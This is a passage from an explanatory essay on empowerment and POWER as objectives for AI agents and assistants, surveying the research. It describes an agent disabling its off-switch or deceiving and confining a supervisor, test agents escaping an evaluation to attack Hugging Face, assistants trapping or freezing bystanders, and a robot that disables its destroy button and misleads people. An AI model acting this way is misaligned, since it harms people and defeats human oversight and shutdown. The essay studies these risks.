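This difference matters when the agent must decide whether to take a risk. Suppose it can have eight options for certain, or toss a coin that leaves it with either 1,024 options or one. The gamble has an average empowerment of 5 bits, compared with 3 bits for the safe choice, so an empowerment maximiser gambles. But the gamble's average POWER is only 0.75, compared with 0.89 for the safe choice, so even an agent that only wants to prepare for one of these random goals should take the eight options rather than maximise empowerment.

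Empowerment and POWER also differ in how they value lasting options. For example, two states might each let the agent stay or move to one neighbouring state. The agent can remain at the first state's neighbour for as long as it likes, but it must return from the second state's neighbour on the next step. Both states have one bit of empowerment at every horizon. For a very patient agent, the first has a POWER of 0.67 and the second only 0.58, because from the second the agent can collect the neighbour's reward at most every other step.

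Turner and colleagues describe two further problems with the usual definition of empowerment. In one example, empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows. In another, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent choose an early outcome and a later one independently. They acknowledge that measuring influence over the whole path, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, might solve such problems.

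### Does power-seeking follow?

Philosophers have questioned how far these arguments apply to real AI. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow found that an agent with random basic desires would be biased towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. He found no similar bias towards the other means that Bostrom lists, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support to the fear of catastrophe.

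If an agent assigns unrelated values to all possible futures, a future in which it is rich is no more likely to be its favourite than one in which it is poor. One can reply that real goals are less random than this. People tend to give machines goals such as earning money, curing diseases or proving theorems, and more resources help with all of these. On the other hand, designers can try to choose goals that don't reward seeking power. Turner and colleagues accept that designers don't pick reward functions at random, but warn that such safe goals may be hard to specify.

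In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the thesis that they will, but concluded that it may not predict much, because one often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a laboratory and a seat in parliament would each let a scientist do things that the other wouldn't. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, since that much power would let them achieve nearly any goal.

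Tarsney's point creates a problem for empowerment as a utility function. Turner and colleagues' theorems do not apply when neither set of options contains a copy of the other. Empowerment still ranks the laboratory and the seat in parliament by assigning each a number of bits, but instrumental convergence gives us no reason to trust that ranking.

Some evidence now comes from AI systems themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often reasoning that this was a general capability that might help the group. The agents had been given tasks that were impossible to solve legitimately, so they sought this infrastructure as a means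 to another goal. The incident shows that present systems can seek general-purpose means without being told to, though it can't show how common such behaviour is.

### A goal that uses up the agent's options

An agent shouldn't necessarily keep collecting options, even if nearly every agent needs them at first. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one road leads to a junction from which the agent can reach three end states, and another leads more directly to two of the three. The junction has a POWER of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the other road. But with random rewards, the direct road is optimal two thirds of the time, because the agent needs the junction only if the third end state is the best.

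This remains true as the discount factor approaches 1, so it contradicts Cannell's claim that the plans become the same. The claim still roughly holds, though, because a patient agent loses very little by arriving a step or two late.

A different example shows a much larger loss. Suppose state H keeps eight outcomes open, and the agent can stay there as long as it likes. One of these outcomes is state G, which pays a reward of 1 per step but which the agent can never leave. H pays nothing. H has an empowerment of 3 bits, and G has none. With a discount factor of 0.99, entering G is worth

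1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

to an agent that wants its reward. An empowerment maximiser never enters, so it gets nothing.

Making the two agents more patient doesn't make them behave more alike. With a discount factor of 0.999, G is worth 1,000, and the empowerment maximiser still stays in H. The other seven outcomes don't change this if they are also final. H is a good starting point for an agent that wants any one of the eight outcomes, but the agent has to leave H to get it.

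A more patient agent loses less by waiting. If the agent that wants G first spends ten steps in H, it loses about 10 per cent of G's value with a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 1 per cent with 0.999. An agent that didn't yet know which of the eight outcomes it wanted could use those steps to find out. Agents with different goals can therefore have instrumental reasons to take similar early steps. But Cannell's claim about the limit requires their plans to remain alike, and the agent that wants G eventually has to give up its options.

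POWER would be no better as a final goal. H has a POWER of 0.89 and G only 0.50, so an agent that maximised POWER would also stay in H forever. Turner and colleagues use the measure to describe what agents with other goals tend to do, and don't propose maximising it.

Cannell agrees that an agent maximising empowerment would save and never spend. He wants learned human values to guide its spending, with empowerment representing only the long-term part of the utility function. He also thinks that much apparent spending converts one kind of empowerment into another. For example, money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, while an expensive meal eaten alone is real spending.

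This division works for the meal but not for G, whose value lies mostly in the distant future. Suppose learned values cover the first ten steps, in which G yields a discounted reward of about 9.6. Entering G reduces empowerment by 3 bits, so the agent will enter only if each bit counts for less than 3.2 units of reward. If learned values cover only the first step, each bit must count for less than a third of a unit. Someone has to choose both the period and the weight given to each bit, and the right choices depend on G's long-run value, which empowerment was supposed to remove the need to know.

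### Mirrors, echoes and dials

The agent in H has real options, but an agent can also raise its score in ways that give it no useful control. If the objective measures influence over later sensor readings, the easiest way to increase it may be to find something that echoes the agent's actions back to its sensors. Cannell's examples are a mirror and a computer command that repeats whatever the agent types. If the agent can type ten characters, each chosen from 32 symbols, the echo gives it 50 bits. Being able to walk into any of eight rooms would give it only 3 bits, so the agent would prefer the echo.

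Cannell proposes measuring the agent's influence over the state of the world, as the agent's own model predicts it. This helps when an action changes only what the agent sees. But the text on the screen is also part of the world, and the agent has just as many ways to change it. Belikov describes a robot that could learn to fill a notebook with random symbols, because anyone who read the notebook could tell what the robot had done.

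Two agents can do something similar by exchanging messages. Belikov supposes that one agent sends a random message and the other predictably sends it back. With a 26-letter alphabet, each agent gains up to log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits of empowerment per letter, even though the exchange achieves nothing.

A switch with many settings creates the same problem without communication. Belikov compares an agent that can't stop flipping one to a person addicted to computer games. A dial with 1,024 settings gives 10 bits of empowerment, however little the setting affects. An agent rewarded for its effective empowerment would keep turning the dial, while one that sought potential empowerment would only need to stand next to it. POWER has the same weakness if every setting gets its own random reward. Avoiding this would require giving similar settings similar rewards, and someone would have to decide which settings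 count as similar.

Belikov doubts that changing the agent alone can solve this problem, which is one reason he proposes worlds with limited resources. Each action could use energy, and the agent's movements could become unreliable when its energy runs low. The agent would then lose empowerment unless it left the dial to recharge. A short-sighted agent might still stay. If low energy reduced the dial to 64 distinguishable settings, the dial would still offer 6 bits, while a charging station might offer only 3. An agent that did recharge could also go straight back to the dial.

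Other agents may interrupt this behaviour by interfering with the dial or competing for it. Belikov points out that they will not stop it if they are predictable, or if each agent gets its own dial and leaves the others alone.

### Options the agent could never find

Channel capacity counts an action even if the agent could never work out that it should take it. Cannell gives the example of cryptocurrency. Some short sequence of keystrokes would give anyone who typed it control of billions of dollars, because it contains the secret key to someone else's account. A simple count of possible outputs therefore treats anyone who can type as already having that money.

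Turner and colleagues make the same point with a winning lottery ticket, and then with a small world that has an astronomical number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that knows where every action leads has 1 bit of empowerment on the left and 1.58 bits on the right. But an agent that has to learn by trial and error will almost certainly never discover the two actions that lead to the third and fourth states. In practice, it is better off on the left, where it can choose between two end states, than on the right, where it can reach only one.

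They solve this by calculating POWER from the policy the agent would actually find for each goal. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 0.50 at the start. This rises to 0.75 once it can reach three of the five end states, and to 0.83 once it can reach all five. By this measure, learning increases an agent's power even if nothing in the world changes. Cannell similarly wants empowerment to count only the outcomes the agent could reach according to a realistic model of its own computation.

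*Active Inference* distinguishes three quantities. Objective empowerment is the control that the world allows in principle, subjective empowerment is the control that the agent believes it has, and true empowerment is the control it actually has. Subjective empowerment is enough to handle the case of a safe with an ordinary combination lock. An agent that doesn't know the combination gives every possible combination the same tiny chance of working, so it doesn't count the safe's contents as an option.

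The cryptocurrency account is harder because the agent may know how to check whether a key is correct, and so have all the information it needs, but lack the computing time to find the key. A model that assumes perfect reasoning would still overestimate the agent's options. To estimate its true empowerment, the agent must predict the limits of its own reasoning.

### An agent that can be unplugged

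The definition of empowerment starts with the agent's actions and leaves out what produces them. It thus treats the agent as if it were outside the world and could always send signals in. A real AI runs on a computer, and someone could cut the wire that carries its commands. If the agent's model assumes that its commands always arrive, the agent will calculate the same 3 bits of empowerment whether the wire is intact or cut.

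Cannell calls such problems Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the body. He proposes that the agent learn a model of itself as a physical object, in which an action is whatever lets it influence the world. It would then recognise that being unplugged leaves it with no empowerment. It would also have to decide which future objects count as itself. If it counted copies, for example, it could protect itself against shutdown by making more of them.

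An agent that doesn't understand that it can be unplugged has no reason to prevent it. Correcting this error in the agent's model gives it a reason, which removes a useful safety property.

Cannell thinks these technical problems matter little for safety, because any powerful AI will have to overcome them. That is plausible for errors in the agent's predictions, since an agent that misunderstands its own body will often fail. It's less convincing for errors in the objective. If the utility function rewards an echo, a very capable agent could know the echo is useless for everything else and still seek it, and greater intelligence would only help it find echoes that score higher.

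### Why such an agent would be dangerous

An agent with an ordinary goal seeks power to achieve that goal, and may stop when more power would no longer help, whereas an empowerment maximiser always benefits from more power. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that an agent may seek power as a direct result of maximising empowerment, and not only as a means to later rewards. If two regions offer the same reward, an agent that only wants the reward may be indifferent between them, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region where it has more control.

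Hayashi and Takahashi also claim that this applies to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable world and plans perfectly for reward. Their equations show only that as a learning agent approaches AIXI's policy, an estimate of its empowerment approaches the true value. The agent could meet this condition without moving to a state where it has more options, so the equations don't establish the claim. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results, which assume unlimited computing power, as mainly conceptual. Their warning about agents that do maximise empowerment doesn't depend on the result about AIXI.

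Suppose such an agent can bring about any of eight outcomes, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a person will switch it off first, whichever outcome it pursues. Its empowerment is then 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits. Disabling the switch would raise this to 3 bits, and because the agent has no other goal, even this small gain is enough reason to disable it.

People can also reduce the agent's empowerment without touching the switch. If a supervisor unpredictably overrules it half the time, its empowerment falls by half, to 1.5 bits. It could regain the rest by persuading, deceiving or confining the supervisor. It might also find people useful, because an agent that others obey can do more than one that acts alone. But it would value them only for the options they gave it, and would ignore their interests unless those interests affected its options.

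The misfires may sometimes make the agent less dangerous. An agent satisfied with a dial would have little reason to take over anything else, though it would still protect the dial and its energy supply. A designer couldn't rely on this, because the agent might later find a larger source of control. Turner and colleagues say that researchers don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. These examples therefore show an incentive, but not how often agents would act on it.

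### Penalising empowerment

Some researchers have instead proposed giving an agent a task and penalising it for having too much empowerment. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) as a way to limit side effects. For example, one might not want a cleaning robot to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. The bucket gives the robot more ways to affect the room, so a penalty on empowerment would discourage it from bringing the bucket in.

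*Minimizing Empowerment for Safety*, a short forum post from 2017, similarly suggests that penalising empowerment in an agent that has a reward function might steer it away from instrumental goals with large effects. The post doesn't test the idea.

Amodei and colleagues had already explained why simply penalizing empowerment wouldn't work. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world, not how much its actions affect it. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. If someone writes down everything the agent does, the agent has a great deal of empowerment, even if its actions have little other effect.

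The penalty could also make the agent destroy things. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot might break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. The agent could even have a reason to disable itself. Suppose it earns 1 unit of reward per step from a task that requires 3 bits of empowerment, and the penalty is half a unit per bit. The agent then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 per step if it works and zero if it has disabled itself. With a penalty of a tenth of a unit per bit, working scores 0.7 and the agent keeps working, but being able to press the button that cuts the power to a million homes then lowers its score by only 0.1.

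## Assistants trained to raise another agent's empowerment

An AI that seeks only its own empowerment values people for the options they give it. Researchers have therefore tried making a person's empowerment the objective instead. Other-empowerment is the capacity of the channel from that person's actions to later states of the world, given the assistant's policy:

E_H(s | π_A) = max over p(a_H) of I(A_H; S′ | s, π_A)

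Here A_H is the person's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, and π_A is the assistant's policy. The assistant is part of the channel, so for a single step the channel's probabilities are an average over the actions a_A that the assistant might take:

p(s′ | a_H, s, π_A) = Σ π_A(a_A | s) p(s′ | a_H, a_A, s)

The assistant looks for the policy that maximizes the discounted sum of E_H over future steps. It gains nothing from options that only it can use.

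### A robot that can open a door

Suppose Ada is in a closed room with four cells, and the horizon is long enough for her to reach any cell that isn't blocked off. She has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. A robot outside can open the door to a hall with 12 more cells. Ada could then reach 16 cells, which would give her 4 bits, so the robot opens the door whether she wants something in the hall or would rather stay where she is.

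Ada's empowerment also depends on how predictable the robot is. Suppose it opens the door half the time at random, and she has to choose her destination in advance. If she chooses a cell in the hall and the door stays shut, she ends up in front of it. The channel capacity is then 2.69 bits. If she knew before choosing whether the door would open, it would average 3 bits, so the uncertainty alone lowers her empowerment by 0.31 bits.

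A robot can also raise a person's empowerment by following orders. If it fetches whichever of eight objects Ada names, she has 3 bits of empowerment without moving, but the same eight orders give her 0 bits if the robot ignores her.

The robot can do all of these calculations without a model of Ada's goal, but it needs to know which actions she can take and what they lead to, including what she can do with its help. As with an agent's own empowerment, someone also has to choose the horizon and which outcomes count.

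### Helping without inferring a goal

Assistants usually infer what a person wants from what they do, and then help them get it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the risk of a wrong inference with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers door B and opens it. A robot that seeks the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D wouldn't increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

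*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) justifies this approach by instrumental convergence. If agents with many different goals need access to many future states, an assistant that provides this access will probably help, whatever the goal is. The theorems by Turner and colleagues support this for most reward functions under certain conditions, but they don't guarantee it for the particular person being helped.

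The idea predates these two papers. In 2016, Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton proposed "coupled empowerment maximisation" for computer-game characters that accompany a player. The companion's objective combined the player's empowerment, its own empowerment, and the capacity of the channel from its actions to the player.

Salge and Polani suggested a similar combination in 2017 as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. Words such as "harm" are hard to define for a machine, so they used three quantities that don't depend on language. The robot would maintain the person's empowerment, its own empowerment, and the person's influence over the robot, which takes the place of obedience, as in the example of the eight objects. Both proposals combine several kinds of empowerment, so someone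 has to decide how to weight them.

### Reachable states in place of channel capacity

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted an assistant that could learn from watching, without a simulator in which to try out another agent's actions. They replaced empowerment with three simpler measures of the choice available to the agent being helped, which they call the leader:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader may be in after n steps.
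- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given its policy.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

In a deterministic world, entropic choice equals the leader's effective empowerment. With noise, it can be higher, because it also counts variety that the leader doesn't control. Immediate choice has a different weakness, because it is almost zero for a leader that knows exactly where it wants to go, even in an open field.

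The assistant's own movements also add variety to a shared world. Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the leader's variety given the assistant's actions, so that the assistant couldn't raise its score by moving around.

The first tests of the measures used two small grids. A leader had already learned to walk to an apple, and an assistant was then trained to maximise the leader's choice. In one grid, a door between the leader and the apple stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. With a long horizon and a discount factor of 0.7, the assistant went to the switch and stayed there. With a short horizon and a discount factor of 0.1, it did nothing useful and the leader never reached the apple.

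In the other grid, the door was always open, but the apple lay at the end of a dead end. With the same objective and a high discount factor, the assistant kept out of the way when its horizon was long, but stood at the entrance and blocked the leader when its horizon was short. The measure gives a low score to a dead end because it offers few choices, so the assistant kept the leader out even though the leader wanted to go there.

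### Inferring a goal or raising empowerment

Du and colleagues compared goal inference with empowerment. A simulated person stood in a grid, trapped by two heavy blocks in a corner or by four in the centre, and tried to walk to a goal. The assistant could push any block into a free neighbouring cell. The goal-inferring version kept a list of possible goals and updated their probabilities after each of the person's steps. The empowerment version sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of person and blocks. Another version used a faster proxy, the variance of the final states.

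Each version had 100 trials with random goals. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
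| Infers it from all cells | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Raises variance | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

Goal inference was the better method when the list of goals was short and correct. All of its failures began when the assistant, still uncertain or mistaken about the goal, pushed a block onto it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and the two stayed like that until time ran out. An assistant that raises empowerment would have moved the block away, because that gives the person another cell to enter.

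The experiment thus shows that assisting through empowerment has an advantage when goals are hard to infer, although the help is slower. An assistant that inferred goals could also have escaped the deadlock by interpreting waiting as a sign of trouble or by asking, so the experiment doesn't show that goal inference must fail this way. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

The variance proxy did well here, but it measures something different from empowerment. Suppose a person can move an object to either −10 or 10. Empowerment is 1 bit, and the variance is 100 if both positions are equally likely. If the person can move it to any of the 21 whole-number positions from −10 to 10, empowerment rises to 4.39 bits but the variance falls to 36.7. Du and colleagues say the proxy also assumes that noise is low and similar everywhere.

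### Foraging, tag and a lunar lander

For larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice, the measure that needs the least computation. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to pick it up. The leader had learned the game with a cooperative partner. With such a partner, its immediate choice averaged 55.3 per cent of the maximum and its reward was 94.3 per cent. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 19.1 and 4.0 per cent.

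They then gave the leader a new partner, whose only reward was the leader's immediate choice. This partner learned to help almost as well as one that received the leader's own reward.

In a game of tag, pursuers chased the leader around an arena with obstacles, and three assistants learned to get in their way. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the assistants were absent, acted at random, or received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because a reward based on the leader's choice gives the assistants feedback at every moment, while a penalty for capture gives feedback only when the leader is caught.

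In both games, immediate choice was calculated directly from the leader's trained policy. That policy reflects what the leader wants, since a skilled forager is undecided mainly when several apples are worth going for. The assistants' reward therefore contained information about the leader's goal, even though they received no description of it.

Du and colleagues tested real people on Lunar Lander, a game that most players find very difficult. The player has to set a spacecraft down between two flags at a random site, using a main thruster and two side thrusters. An artificial copilot could change the player's commands, but only if it estimated that a command was worse than the best alternative by more than a set margin. It learned from a mixed reward:

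R = R_task + c · E_H

R_task covers aims that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c is the weight on the person's empowerment. In this experiment, the variance proxy replaced E_H. The copilot learned to stabilise the craft, and players landed successfully more often than with a copilot that had no empowerment term. The empowerment copilot did not outperform a copilot that knew the landing site.

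The weight c on empowerment had to be chosen carefully. When it was too high, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, probably because a craft in the air can still go to many places, while landing ends the game. This is the spending problem from the last section, except that here the assistant prevents someone else from giving up their options.

### Influence over the states a person actually visits

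Hovering raises the number of places a player could go, including many that no player wants to reach. Vivek Myers and colleagues try to avoid this in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) by using effective empowerment, the influence of the person's present behaviour. They argue that this helps the person reach the states they want rather than all possible states.

Empowerment via Successor Representations learns from experience which later states tend to follow from the person's current action. The assistant receives a high reward when knowing this action greatly changes the prediction of later states. The method needs neither a simulator nor a model of the person's reward function, so it can handle larger worlds than methods that list every outcome.

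Suppose Ada divides her time between the kitchen and the study. Opening the cellar raises her potential empowerment but not her effective empowerment, because she never goes there. Using effective empowerment is an improvement if she has no interest in the cellar. But if she stays away only because it has always been locked, the assistant may never learn that opening it would help.

### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

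*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar idea to text with Empower, a method for training programming assistants based on language models. The assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. Training needs only code that people have written, without labels for what they were trying to achieve.

From each point in such an example, a language model estimates how likely each piece of the following text was. The method then takes the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold and trains the assistant to suggest it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The combined probability is 0.77 after three words and 0.46 after four, so the assistant learns to suggest only the first three.

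A combined probability of 0.5 corresponds to one bit of surprise, so this threshold limits the assistant to about one bit of unpredictable text. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the method approximates an upper bound on the empowerment of the text the assistant writes. Programmers lose little by not writing low-empowerment text themselves, and when the assistant writes it for them, they more quickly reach a point where their choices matter.

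Unpredictable text is not always important, though. An assistant trained this way would leave a hard-to-guess variable name to the programmer, even if the name has no effect on what the program does. It would also fill in a dangerous default setting if that setting was predictable.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a reason to care about the aim, even if this method captures only part of it. The study examined a large number of real conversations with AI assistants and found a meaningful potential for disempowering users. It suggests that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment. "Empowerment" is broader here than channel capacity and includes people's clarity, confidence and ability to act on their own values, so the study isn't evidence that raising a person's channel capacity would empower them in this sense.

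### A second person in the building

Now suppose there is a second person, Ben, in another four-cell room. The door to Ada's room is a sliding panel, and opening it blocks Ben's doorway. At the start, Ben can walk into the hall and Ada can't. The robot could also unlock a four-cell storeroom that only Ada can enter.

| Robot's action | Ada | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
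| Slides the panel | 4 bits | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| Unlocks the storeroom | 3 bits | 4 bits | 7 bits |

A robot that maximises only Ada's empowerment slides the panel and shuts Ben in. Its objective doesn't include Ben's loss. A robot that maximises the sum of Ada's and Ben's empowerment unlocks the storeroom, which is better for Ben. But if Ada wants to go to the hall, this robot leaves her stuck.

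In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found both effects in trained assistants. They built a set of grid worlds with an assistant, a user it should help, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each got a reward for reaching a goal. Both could stand on the goal at the same time, so they didn't have to compete for it. The assistant did not see either person's goal.

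In one world, the user started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant pushed the box into a narrow hallway, where it blocked the bystander, and never pulled it back. The user would have had just as much freedom if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much.

In two other worlds, the assistant had no body and could move any box on the grid. In one of these, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps. Its reward had no term for the bystander, and it learned to freeze the bystander more and more often during training because a motionless bystander got in the user's way less.

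Yang and colleagues repeated these experiments with four objectives: empowerment, the variance proxy from Du and colleagues, and the discrete and entropic choice measures from Franzmeyer and colleagues. All four significantly reduced the bystander's empowerment in all four worlds. To calculate empowerment, Yang and colleagues assumed that the user acts at random. This gives a lower bound on the user's potential empowerment, although they describe it as a lower bound on effective empowerment. A user who always does the same thing has no effective empowerment, but the random policy would still give a positive value.

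### How often bystanders lose

Yang and colleagues also moved the goals and the key that people needed to fetch first, to make 110 variations of the first world. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there.

The walls, boxes and starting positions were the same in all 110 variations. The assistant's objective doesn't depend on the goals, so it would probably behave in much the same way wherever they are. The variations are therefore closer to one repeated test than to 110 separate ones, and they don't establish that the effect is nearly universal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the layouts by hand and that the effect requires a bottleneck. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 version of the work with a lower rate, between 27 and 56 per cent of procedurally generated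 environments. That is still frequent enough to matter in a home or hospital, where people share doorways and equipment.

When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the harm largely disappeared. The assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The bystander's reward went up, but the user's went down. Adding more people would also require the assistant to know what each of them can do.

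### Power as the ability to reach goals

An assistant that maximizes a plain sum can still leave one person with little empowerment in order to give another more. If some action gave Ada 7 bits and left Ben with 1, the sum would be 8 bits, more than the 7 bits from unlocking the storeroom. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids such trade-offs. The paper also objects to channel capacity itself, because it doesn't measure whether a person can achieve anything they might want.

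Their measure starts from a list of possible goals, each defined as a set of states in which the person would have what they want. For each goal g, the robot calculates the person's capability C_g, the discounted probability that they would reach g if they tried. The robot needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, including their mistakes, but it doesn't need to know which goal a person has. It then combines the capabilities into the person's individual power:

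I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, which equals their empowerment if each goal is a single outcome. With ζ = 2, unreliable goals count for less. Four goals that each succeed half the time give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, while two certain goals give 1 bit.

For several people, the combined power at one moment is

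P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ determines how strongly the measure favours those with little power. With ξ = 1, unlocking the storeroom gives P = 2.42 bits. Sliding the panel gives 1.68, the same as doing nothing, and the action that gives Ada 7 bits and Ben 1 gives only 0.98.

With ξ = 3, reducing one person from 1 bit to none outweighs any gain for up to seven others who each have 1 bit. In general, the limit is 2^ξ − 1 people. Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from their own list of conditions for a fair measure, and someone still has to set ξ. Other formulas combine power over time and across uncertain futures, and they also give extra weight to the worst cases.

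The robot should then favour actions with higher scores without always taking the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham recommend this because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and fully maximising it could push those aspects to extremes.

### What a power-preserving robot would do

Including human error changes the robot's behaviour. Suppose it can offer a menu with any number of options, and a person picks the option they want with probability

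e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where k is the number of options and β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 3, power is highest with 19 options, when the person gets what they want 53 per cent of the time and has 2.40 bits. With 100 options, their success rate drops to 17 per cent and their power to 1.51 bits. Channel capacity would be 6.64 bits with 100 working buttons and would keep rising as the robot added more.

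The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person presses the wrong one of two buttons 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching the goal by 1 per cent. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability is 0.891. If it asks the person to repeat the order, and starts again when the two orders differ, capability rises to 0.964. Asking for a third order lowers it to 0.958, so the robot asks for two.

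Heitzig and Potham find that the robot would make binding commitments about its future behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. In their model of shutdown, it usually lets a person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because losing its help forever would hurt the person much more than losing it for a while. They also expect the robot to sometimes mislead people about each other's intentions when false beliefs would let those people achieve more.

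These results come from mathematical models with very few states and a simulated person whose behaviour the robot already knows. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, also refers to a learning experiment in a grid world and calls tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings a crucial next step.

### Influence over things nobody wants

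To determine how far channel capacity can differ from the ability to reach goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add a measure that lies between the two, called goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer who sees only those states could learn about the goal.

Suppose a robot assists a person who has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. One version of the robot blocks all four goals but gives the person a board with seven switches. At each step, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences and empowerment is 9 bits. Another version freezes the switches and leaves the goals open. The person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible sequences and empowerment is about 3.70 bits.

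An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the switches, although the person can then achieve nothing they want. Goal revelation is 2 bits with the reachable goals but zero with the switches, because someone pursuing a blocked goal leaves the switches alone. Adding more switches or more steps would strengthen the assistant's preference for the switches. They play the same role as the dial in the last section, except that the assistant provides them for someone else.

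Goal revelation also doesn't measure whether people get what they want. Suppose a machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, each of which works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise produces nothing. An observer gains 0.9 bits about what the person wanted. If someone swaps the wiring and the person keeps following the old labels, the person never gets the right drink. The observer still gains 0.9 bits, because coffee now reliably means that the person wanted tea. Most people would notice the swap and adapt, though this might be harder with an interface that has hundreds of controls.

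### From attainment to empowerment

The three measures form a chain:

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Directed information here is the influence that the person's actual behaviour has on what happens, and empowerment is the closed-loop version over the whole sequence of states. B is a minimum that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate from individual power. If people usually get what they try for, an observer can usually guess the goal from the result, so what happens must contain information about it. For N goals that can't be reached together, and a probability e that such a guess is wrong, the minimum is

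B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The correctly wired drinks machine has N = 2 and e = 0.1, which gives B = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. With the wiring swapped, B is zero. Raising individual power therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the other quantities, but high empowerment guarantees nothing about whether people reach their goals.

To compare the measures in less contrived worlds, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states with eight actions and five outcomes, each a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits, and B 0.274 bits. The measures tended to rise together, but within groups of 50 states, the same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation only 57.8 per cent of the time, and on both goal revelation and B only 41.8 per cent of the time. These worlds contained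 no useless switches or swapped buttons, so the measures could differ more in real interfaces.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that the language model Claude did the derivations and wrote the code, and that other model instances checked the work. The small examples are easy to verify by hand, but the general proofs would benefit from independent review.

They also propose a way to monitor assistants already in use. From records of many sessions, one estimates p, the share in which people got what they were trying for, and q, the average share of all possible goals that a session satisfied. Goal revelation is then at least

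p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If there are ten possible goals, people succeed 80 per cent of the time, and a typical session satisfies one goal, the formula gives 1.97 bits out of a possible 3.32. If a session satisfies eight of the ten goals whatever the person does, people still succeed 80 per cent of the time, but p and q are both 0.8 and the result is zero. The formula can also give a positive value when the system consistently frustrates people, so one has to check that p is greater than q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against using the result as a reward, because an assistant trained to raise it could corrupt the measurement.

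## Is empowering others enough for an altruistic agent?

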